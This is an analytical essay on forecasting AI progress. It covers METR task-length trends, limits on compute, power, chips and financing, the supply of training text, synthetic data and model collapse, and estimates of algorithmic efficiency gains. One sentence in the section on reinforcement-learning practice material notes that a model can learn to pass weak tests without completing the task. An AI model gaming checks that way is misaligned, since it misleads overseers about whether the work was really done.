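The direction of the trend and its rough pace hold up well. Barry's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6, which corrects for noise and excludes publicly available tasks, is 5 hours 9 minutes. That is about 90 times the 3.5 minutes METR measured for the first version of GPT-4, released 35 months earlier. If the GPT-4 figure is right, horizons doubled every 5.4 months, compared with every 4.6 months using the published estimate of 12 hours.

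Dates for particular milestones are much less certain. Suppose a model has a measured horizon of 40 hours, the true horizon could be up to 2.3 times higher or lower, and the doubling time is between 3 and 5 months. AI would then reach a one-month horizon (167 hours) between 3 and 16 months after that model.

This range assumes that growth stays exponential, which the data cannot establish. Moss found that several growth curves fit METR's results about equally well but give very different forecasts. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, depend heavily on whether each doubling is assumed to be easier or harder than the last. According to Kwa, changing this assumption alone can move the project's date for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

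Nguyen and Fithian had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen beyond that point. Cotra suggests it might flatten because a month-long software project usually breaks down into smaller pieces that different people can work on, while a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and coordinate with each other, they might manage much longer projects without much further improvement. Cotra doubts this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. Cunningham has proposed measuring long projects by the calendar time a large human team would need, so that work people can easily divide among themselves would not count as one very long task.

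## Estimates of how far computing power can grow

The task-length trend can continue only if its inputs keep growing, and compute is the one researchers have measured best. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. To estimate how long this can last, researchers project the growth and compare it with what power companies, chip factories and investors could supply.

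### Ceilings on a single training run

The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Epoch AI then took each input separately and estimated the largest run that its supply in 2030 would allow.

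The calculation for electric power begins with Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts for the whole run. A run on trend for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts, which is about the output of six large nuclear reactors.

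American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW. If that grew 15% a year, it would reach about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest AI company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would get about 8 GW.

The margin between 8 GW and 6 GW could easily disappear, because the 30 GW is the difference between two large numbers. If data-centre capacity grew by 12% a year, only about 19 GW would remain for AI and 5 GW for the largest run, less than the 6 GW needed. Epoch AI's range for the largest run was 2 to 45 GW.

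Epoch AI estimated that the 2030 training run would need almost 20 million H100 chips, or newer chips with the same total computing power. If no company could get more than a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. Production depends less on silicon wafers than on two later steps: making high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected chip output to grow by 30% to 100% a year, which would be enough for the run, though the estimate was very uncertain.

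Communication delays set a more distant limit. A training program processes data in batches and adjusts the model after each one, so batches must run in sequence. Adding chips allows larger batches, but increasing batch size beyond a certain point helps little. If a developer trained one model in data centres across the United States, and each adjustment required signals to go twice around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, each adjustment would take 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would then have time for about 240 million adjustments, which Epoch AI calculated is enough for a run about 3 million times the size of GPT-4's. Delays between chips inside a data centre matter more, because signals have to pass between chips at every layer of the neural network. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimates that moving data could start to limit runs at about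 1,000 times GPT-4's size, perhaps around 2027, unless developers find ways to use much larger batches.

| Limit | Largest run possible in 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 (2024 estimate) | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 500–15,000 | Largest site at about 1.1 GW in spring 2026 |
| Power across several sites | 1,000–100,000 | OpenAI forecasts over 10 GW in total for 2027 |
| Chips and memory | 5,000–250,000 | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 |
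| Communication delays | 150,000–5,000,000 | Largest known run about 25 times GPT-4 |
| Money | No ceiling calculated | Industry spending near $1 trillion a year |

The limits on power and chips look further away than they did in 2024. Under the 2024 calculation, the largest company would have about 10 GW in 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and at that rate it would pass 100 million H100-equivalents in mid-2027.

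Forecast capacity may not all become working data centres, though. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warning in October 2025 that the company might have chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Memory has also become scarce. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here* that the price of one common type of memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and expects shortages until new factories open in 2028. The power needed could also exceed the 2024 estimate. Epoch AI and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, later estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW.

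### Money

Epoch AI's 2024 study set no limit on spending. Epoch AI estimated that the chips for a 2030 training run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and argued that this could be worth paying because the world spends about $60 trillion a year on labour. By May 2026 the industry was spending nearly $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres, almost 1% of world output.

The large cloud companies used to pay for this out of their earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building at the same pace.

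So far lenders have been willing to finance growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a build-out that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. About $35 billion of the debt pays for Google-designed chips, which Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest block of loans with this protection pays 5.75% interest, while a smaller block without it pays 8.5%. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so the protection explains only part of the difference. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

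The Information instead argues that capital has become the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that one gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. The Anthropic deals are good evidence against this for the next year or two, but weaker evidence about 2029. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, further fourfold growth in their compute would require capital spending to more than double every year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of current world output. Investors would pay this only if AI were already transforming the economy.

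A forum essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that without such a commercial success, funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029. It estimates that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. Compute would still grow, because companies would keep adding chips and each generation of chips would be better than the last.

### Why larger build-outs take longer

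Growth can slow even if no input runs out. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that investors will not commit a trillion dollars all at once, because nobody knows what such an investment would earn. They will pay for one expansion, see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next. Each round takes longer than the last, because larger projects have longer lead times between planning and use.

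| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Suppose a company expands its compute tenfold in each of three successive rounds, which take two, three and four years. Its compute grows 3.2-fold a year in the first round, 2.2-fold in the second and 1.8-fold in the third. In their projection for OpenAI, longer lead times delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035. They acknowledge that the effect could be considerably smaller, since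 builders can sometimes work faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal.

Data centres provide some support for the argument. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI site had doubled about every seven months since August 2024. In mid-2026 it expected Colossus 2, in Tennessee, to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and no site to overtake it until October 2027. The largest site planned for January 2028 would have 3.7 million, so capacity would double about every ten months from July 2026. But companies could still speed up other projects or announce new ones.

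Spending has not slowed in the way Edelman and Ho expected. They used OpenAI's spending to estimate that its stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026, OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's lenders also committed money before the new capacity had earned anything, although they release it in stages as the equipment arrives.

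Companies can also avoid long lead times by renting capacity that already exists. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first Colossus site and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year. This gave Anthropic more compute without adding any to the world's supply. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly added chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

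The lead-time argument therefore seems to fit the world's supply better than it fits the leading companies. However, early hints of slowing can be misleading. A report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described "initial signs" that diminishing returns were discouraging ever-larger models, but training compute kept growing.

### Growth from a rising share

The leading companies' compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the world's.

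Edelman and Ho pointed out that a developer can keep increasing its training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, even if its total compute is growing more slowly, by moving chips to training from other uses. Reinforcement learning has benefited even more from such shifts because it started as a very small share of training.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 10% in the first year and to 50% in the second. The compute spent on reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold in the first year and 20-fold in the second. In the third year it could grow at most eightfold, and only if developers gave up pretraining altogether. After that it could grow at most fourfold a year. A developer can make this shift only once, and with reinforcement learning's share already above half, most of the extra growth from it has already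 happened.

The early 2026 forecast that horizons would grow more slowly followed from this arithmetic. Under that forecast, the doubling time would return to seven months in 2027, but after two years of faster growth, horizons would still be about ten times longer than under the old trend.

METR's November 2026 update showed no slowdown. Reinforcement learning must have lost much of its extra growth by now, so either the effect is delayed or other improvements have made up for it. The forecast included the possibility that models might become useful enough to speed up research inside AI companies. The results for 2027 will be a better test, because few of the models METR measures by then will have benefited from a rise in reinforcement learning's share of computing power.

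### The cost of running agents on long tasks

Developers also need compute to run their models for customers. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's capacity was not keeping up with demand, so paying customers hit usage limits and outages. The following month, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it combines tokens from cheap and expensive models.

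Long tasks put particular pressure on this capacity because, for every token an agent produces, the chips have to fetch stored data about all the text it has processed so far. Epoch AI estimated that the latest-generation Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce about 20 billion tokens a second when each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only about 500 million, or 40 times fewer, when each contained 128,000.

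If agents become much more expensive as tasks get longer, the time-horizon trend could be misleading about what is practical. METR tries to measure the best a model can do at any cost, so it lets each model use more tokens until its performance stops improving. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) uses a METR chart of performance against cost to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour at its most economical task length and $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with about $120 an hour for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and Ord concludes that the METR trend was partly the result of unsustainable spending by developers.

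A 2026 reply, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, instead examines the cost of the tasks that models completed. Completed tasks near a model's 50% horizon typically cost about 3% as much as paying a person to do them, and this percentage did not rise as horizons grew. The reply also recalculates the trend by counting a success only if it cost less than a given fraction of the human price. The horizon still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, even when that fraction was one thirty-second.

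The two analyses disagree because Ord divides the largest budget allowed for any task by the model's 50% horizon. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, which need a large budget. This is like calculating a taxi's price per mile by dividing the fare for its longest trip by the length of a typical one. GPT-5, for example, completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Ord also had to rely on estimated prices for o3 and GPT-5, which account for much of the upward trend.

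The reply uses the better method to judge whether costs are rising. Its main weakness is that models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failed attempts made several early reasoning models look more expensive but did not produce an upward trend. Spending per task has therefore risen with longer horizons, roughly in line with the cost of the human labour replaced. However, the data only cover horizons of minutes to hours, and the cost of week-long tasks could follow a different pattern.

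The first successes at a given task length may be too expensive to be useful, but they may soon become cheaper. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports an estimate by Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs ten times too much becomes affordable in 12 to 17 months.

### When a compute shortage would show in the trend

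A shortage of inference compute would appear in usage limits and prices, not in the task-length trend. METR tests each model on only a few hundred tasks, so it can give the model a generous compute budget even when the developer is limiting customers' usage. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, while time horizons continued to grow quickly.

A shortage of training or experimental compute would show in measured time horizons only once it had begun to limit developers. Until then, companies can make up for slower growth in the world's supply by increasing their share of it and by moving chips from other uses into training. For some months after compute growth slows, METR will still be measuring models that developers trained before the slowdown. How much the growth of time horizons then slows depends on how closely it follows the growth of compute,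 which economists have tried to model.

Forecasters would probably also need about a year of new models to distinguish a slowdown from measurement error. If the doubling time rose from four months to seven, horizons would grow 3.3-fold over the next year instead of eightfold, reaching about 41% of their expected length. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from about half its estimated horizon to more than double.

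## Estimates of the data supply and experiments on stretching it

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) reports that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3%. Larger models need more text to make good use of their size, so many researchers have expected text to run out first. The predicted date has already slipped once, and developers have found several partial substitutes for new text.

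### The stock of human text

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They estimated how much text people have put on the public web, and when the training set of a leading model would reach that size. The revised formula for the stock is:

tokens in year y = web pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte × (1 + growth rate)^(y − 2024)

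They estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token. These figures give a total of about 440 trillion tokens. The published median, which comes from simulating the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but developers can train on good text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated was equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

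The largest training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion reaches 400 trillion in just under four years. Epoch AI's full projection, which also allows for limits on compute, gave a median date of 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers usually train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, which would bring the date forward by about a year.

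Because demand grows exponentially, the date of the shortage is much less uncertain than the size of the stock. The top of the 95% interval for the stock is 16 times the bottom, but demand growing 2.4-fold a year would cover that difference in about three years. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding social media posts and private messages would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and doing so would gravely violate users' privacy.

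The original 2022 version gave an earlier date, 2026, for high-quality text. According to Fortune (2024), the date moved partly because researchers learned to make better use of the data they had. In October 2026, the Chinese newspaper reporter 姚 (2026) still quoted the 2026–2032 range in *大模型竞争进入下半场*.

Elon Musk has claimed that AI has exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this way of describing the problem. So far the shortage seems to be causing diminishing returns rather than halting progress. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI may change society, thinks limited text has already reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs, but that reinforcement learning kept overall progress going.

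Developers now plan for scarce text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), small test runs must have the same data limits as the final run to predict which changes will help it. A method that works well on fresh text may do little for a model that sees the same text several times. The shortage also differs between languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

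### Training on the same text more than once

The simplest way to stretch a fixed amount of text is to repeat it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models on different amounts of repeated text. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They measured each model's loss, which is its error in predicting text it was not trained on. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens without repetition.

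They fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and its estimated value from the experiments is about 15.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text, as a multiple of U | Average value of each pass |
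|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 64 | 15.8 | 25% |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | – |

The bottom rows are too optimistic for ordinary training. Kim and colleagues found that after too many passes a model starts to memorise its training text, and its loss on new text rises.

R* may also be much smaller for large models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that R* falls as models grow and as they get more text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula gives an R* of about 4 for a 600-million-parameter model and about 0.6 for a 70-billion-parameter one. By this estimate, repeating text could help the larger model no more than adding 60% more new text would.

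That extrapolates to a model more than 100 times larger than any they trained, and some evidence suggests it is too pessimistic. By the formula, four passes over the text should have been equivalent to 2.7 times as much unique text for the 8.7-billion-parameter model in the 2023 experiments, but the model did almost as well as it would have with four times as much.

### Using compute in place of text

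Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with a fixed 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. They used weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising, at up to 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). Together, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised the estimate to 5.17 times.

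Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but Kim and colleagues showed that one small model trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement. They also continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight using 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on maths benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model using all 73 billion. Some of this gain came from better settings. Smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5% on the same 4 billion tokens, and the model that used the full set did not have this advantage.

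*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) goes further by saving a copy of the model after every two passes, training each new copy partly to imitate the previous one, and combining the copies' predictions using weights learned from separate text. With 100 million tokens and 960 passes in total, a model of 1.8 billion parameters reached a loss that a standard baseline method would have needed 12.9 times as much text to match. Diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it one token at a time, may also help. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports an advantage for them.

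If training sets would otherwise grow 2.4-fold a year, a 5.17-fold gain delays the shortage by nearly two years and a 12.9-fold gain by nearly three. Kim and colleagues found similar gains from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, but it is uncertain whether the gains would hold for a full-scale training set of 15 trillion tokens, which is almost 10,000 times larger.

Stretching text also takes a lot of compute. Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss from 100 million tokens by using about 7,000 times as much compute as the most efficient single pass. At fourfold growth a year, compute would take more than six years to increase that much. Few developers would go to this extreme, but stretching text makes them more dependent on the growth of compute.

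### Text written by models

Developers can also use models to write training text, called synthetic text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. Some of the synthetic text was web pages that a model had rewritten in a clearer style or as questions and answers. The rest was textbooks that the model wrote from keywords or outlines.

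At larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten pages alone were no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of synthetic text, because the web text was unfiltered and rewriting a bad page also cleans it up. Synthetic text also helped less as models grew, as Qin and colleagues found for paraphrased text.

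The arrangement of the text matters too. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, produced 32 rewritten versions of each document in a set of 200 million tokens. Training on these as separate documents had the same effect as having 1.48 times as much real text, and joining the versions of each document into one long document raised this to 1.64. The best method, which split each original document into pieces and inserted explanations of how one piece led to the next, reached 1.80. But the synthetic text was written by Llama 3.1, from a family of models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the small model trained on that text was learning indirectly from far more than 200 million.

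Relying on synthetic text can eventually ruin a model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. The later models made more errors and lost the rarer parts of the original data, an effect known as model collapse. Keeping a random 10% of the real data in each round made the damage minor.

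Rare facts disappear first because each generation learns from a finite sample. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model generates a million documents for its successor. Even if the model has learned the exact frequency, there is a 37% chance that none of the documents mentions the fact. If so, the successor cannot learn it, and neither can any model that learns only from the successor.

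*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when synthetic text adds to human text instead of replacing it, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also concludes that enough real data keeps models stable. The most worrying contrary result is a proof, described in the survey *Context Collapse* (2026), that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Kang and colleagues used over 300 times that proportion of rewritten pages and saw no sign of this effect, although their textbook mixtures showed some of the patterns that the theory predicts. Rewriting is probably safer because each page is based on a human original. These experiments covered only one generation, so they don't rule out slower damage over several.

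### From text to practice material

For reinforcement learning, a developer has to supply a different kind of data: tasks, environments in which a model can attempt them, and graders that reliably tell success from failure. For a programming task, the environment might be a copy of a software project with its files and tools, and the grader might be a set of tests. If the tests are weak, the model can learn to pass them without completing the task.

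A large industry now produces this material. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build example financial models. Snorkel AI, which sells training datasets, tripled in value in a year, to more than $3.5 billion, according to 姚. In China, a recording of a real user's work can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (very roughly $150 to $450), and a complex job involving several tools can cost about 10,000 yuan, according to *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

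Money alone does not guarantee useful practice material. The same article describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the people who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. They prepared the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Buyers have responded by running training experiments on each supplier's data and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't help.

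Long tasks are a particular problem because the model often gets only one result at the end. If each attempt is graded only as a pass or a fail, an attempt that takes an agent 100 hours gives a developer one result to train on, the same as an attempt that takes 10 minutes. Because agents work faster than people, a 100-hour attempt could correspond to months of human work.

| | 10-minute attempts | 100-hour attempts |
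|---|---|---|
| Results from one agent running for 100 hours | 600 | 1 |
| Running time for 10,000 results, across all agents | About 1,700 hours | 1 million hours |
| Shortest time for 100 rounds of training, one after another | 17 hours | 14 months |
| Chance of success if the agent gets each 10 minutes right 99% of the time | 99% | 0.2% |

More chips would let the developer run more attempts at once but would not shorten the 14 months if each round can start only after the previous one finishes. Most of the long attempts would also fail, and the developer could not tell from the final result alone which of the 600 ten-minute stretches went wrong.

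Developers can avoid some of this by grading intermediate steps. Forethought points out that models now often take hundreds or thousands of steps before receiving a reward, so grading each step would provide much more data, though the gain would come only once. Developers can also train on shorter tasks and rely on the skills carrying over to longer ones. Time horizons have kept growing quickly, so developers have evidently coped so far. It is much less certain whether skills will carry over from week-long tasks to month-long ones.

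### Forethought's case that data will not stop acceleration

Forethought has examined how data shortages would affect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods and the improved systems make the next improvements faster, while the supply of chips grows only slowly. It concludes that shortages would slow the early stages but not stop progress from accelerating. It would be surprised if shortages more than doubled the explosion's length.

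The most intuitive objection is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought accepts that current methods need that many examples, but expects AI researchers to invent a method that learns from as few as a person does. It expects this method to work on real jobs even if AI systems developed it entirely on computer tasks. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, mastered both chess and Go with the same learning method, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. The Transformer, the network design behind language models, also turned out to work for images and sound.

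The distinction between a trained network and a learning method is a good one, but the two AI examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because neither system had to learn from a few examples. AlphaZero could play itself an unlimited number of times, and Transformers had the internet to learn from. Humans are better evidence. Evolution shaped human learning for survival on the savanna, yet people can also use it to learn string theory. That shows such a method is possible, but not that AI systems would find it quickly.

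Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain about 300 years of experience per job. Companies might refuse to share such valuable data, but AI developers could pay a company well for it, or train a separate model that only that company could use. Forethought expects competition to push most companies to agree, so that AI could do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. The calculation works well for jobs made up of short tasks. But each person's recording would cover only four months, so an AI system would see few long projects from start to finish.

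The next objection is that AI progress has depended on exponentially growing training sets, which cannot keep growing. Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. This is right about experiments, but Forethought also thinks much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. If so, a forecast that extrapolates from past software progress assumes that data will keep improving.

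Better data could become harder to find once AI surpasses human experts. Developers now improve their data by filtering human text, paying specialists and copying real software, but none of these provides examples of superhuman work. Forethought expects AI systems to produce their own examples by thinking for longer, and by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. It argues that having to do this makes every later step harder by a similar amount, so progress still accelerates. For example, if every step takes 50% longer, two successive steps that would have taken four months and one month take six months and six weeks instead.

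The argument depends on the handicap staying about the same. If the second step took six times longer instead of 50% longer, both steps would take six months and there would be no acceleration. That could happen if checking gets harder as the work moves beyond what people understand. Mathematics and programming are less exposed because a computer can check many of the answers, but work without clear tests of success could be badly affected.

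Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax". AI systems know current methods well partly because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs about them. A method that an AI system had just invented would have no such material, so AI systems might understand their own discoveries less well than the methods those discoveries replaced. Forethought answers that they could write the missing material themselves, but would have to do similar work for each new method. The experiments on synthetic text suggest that this work could be substantial, because the best results came from mixing synthetic text with human text, and no human text would exist about a new invention.

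These arguments mostly concern what happens after AI matches human researchers. Forethought thinks data shortages could significantly delay that point, because there is plenty of data on programming but little on research judgement, and reinforcement learning still seems to generalise only to a limited extent. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that good judgement in a fast-moving field may require a human-level ability to learn from few examples. In that case, the explosion could not start until AI had this ability, which Forethought expects the explosion to produce.

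### When a data shortage would show in the trend

A shortage of text or of practice material for software work would show up in METR's trend only after it had begun to slow developers down. Even then, other improvements could hide it, as reinforcement learning did when gains from more text were shrinking.

A data shortage in other fields would not show up in METR's measurements, because METR's tasks all involve software, where public examples are plentiful and tests can grade much of the work automatically. Robots have had no comparable supply of data to learn from. That is starting to change, according to Lorica (2026) in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, which reports that one company has trained on more than a million hours of human video and another has turned 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of robot training data. If those efforts failed, robots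 might stop improving while the software horizon kept doubling every four months. To detect such a shortage, forecasters would need to measure horizons separately in each field, on tasks that people in that field do.

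## Training experiments on algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than compute or data because researchers can't count ideas as they count chips or tokens. They measure it indirectly, by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. Experiments that retrain old models suggest that a large part of this reduction came from a few changes of method whose full benefit appears only in large training runs. Most forecasts instead treat the reduction as a steady yearly gain that will continue whatever happens to compute.

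### Progress as compute saved

Suppose a developer needs 27 million chip-hours in 2025 to train a model to a certain test score. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same score takes 9 million chip-hours in 2026, 3 million in 2027 and 1 million in 2028. A developer who still uses 27 million in 2028 gets a model that would have taken 729 million with 2025 methods. If the developer also increases compute fivefold a year, the growth rate the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest models, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 3,400-fold over the three years.

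Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early measurement of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that by 2019, matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. They warned that the measure leaves out new capabilities. When a method first makes something possible, doing it the old way would often take so much compute that the ratio means little.

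The usual historical estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a formula for a model's error in predicting text:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues represent better algorithms by letting each parameter and token count for more every year. Their preferred fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). This is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, which forecasters usually round to three.

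The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which they don't. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, now gives a higher and much less certain estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he guesses that the gain is around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike the 2024 study, this guess includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. It is the most recent replacement for the 2024 estimate, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still pooled the 2024 figure with three others.

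Other estimates use different evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how fast the price of running open models has fallen and divides out the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds the smallest training run that has reached each level of capability and tracks how quickly that minimum size shrinks.

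| Source | Evidence | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Errors of 231 models in predicting text | 2.7× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | About 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | 6× (range 2–50×) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's 2026 guess) | Judgement based on published estimates | 10× (range 2–50×) |
| MIRI | Smallest training run at each level | About 60× |

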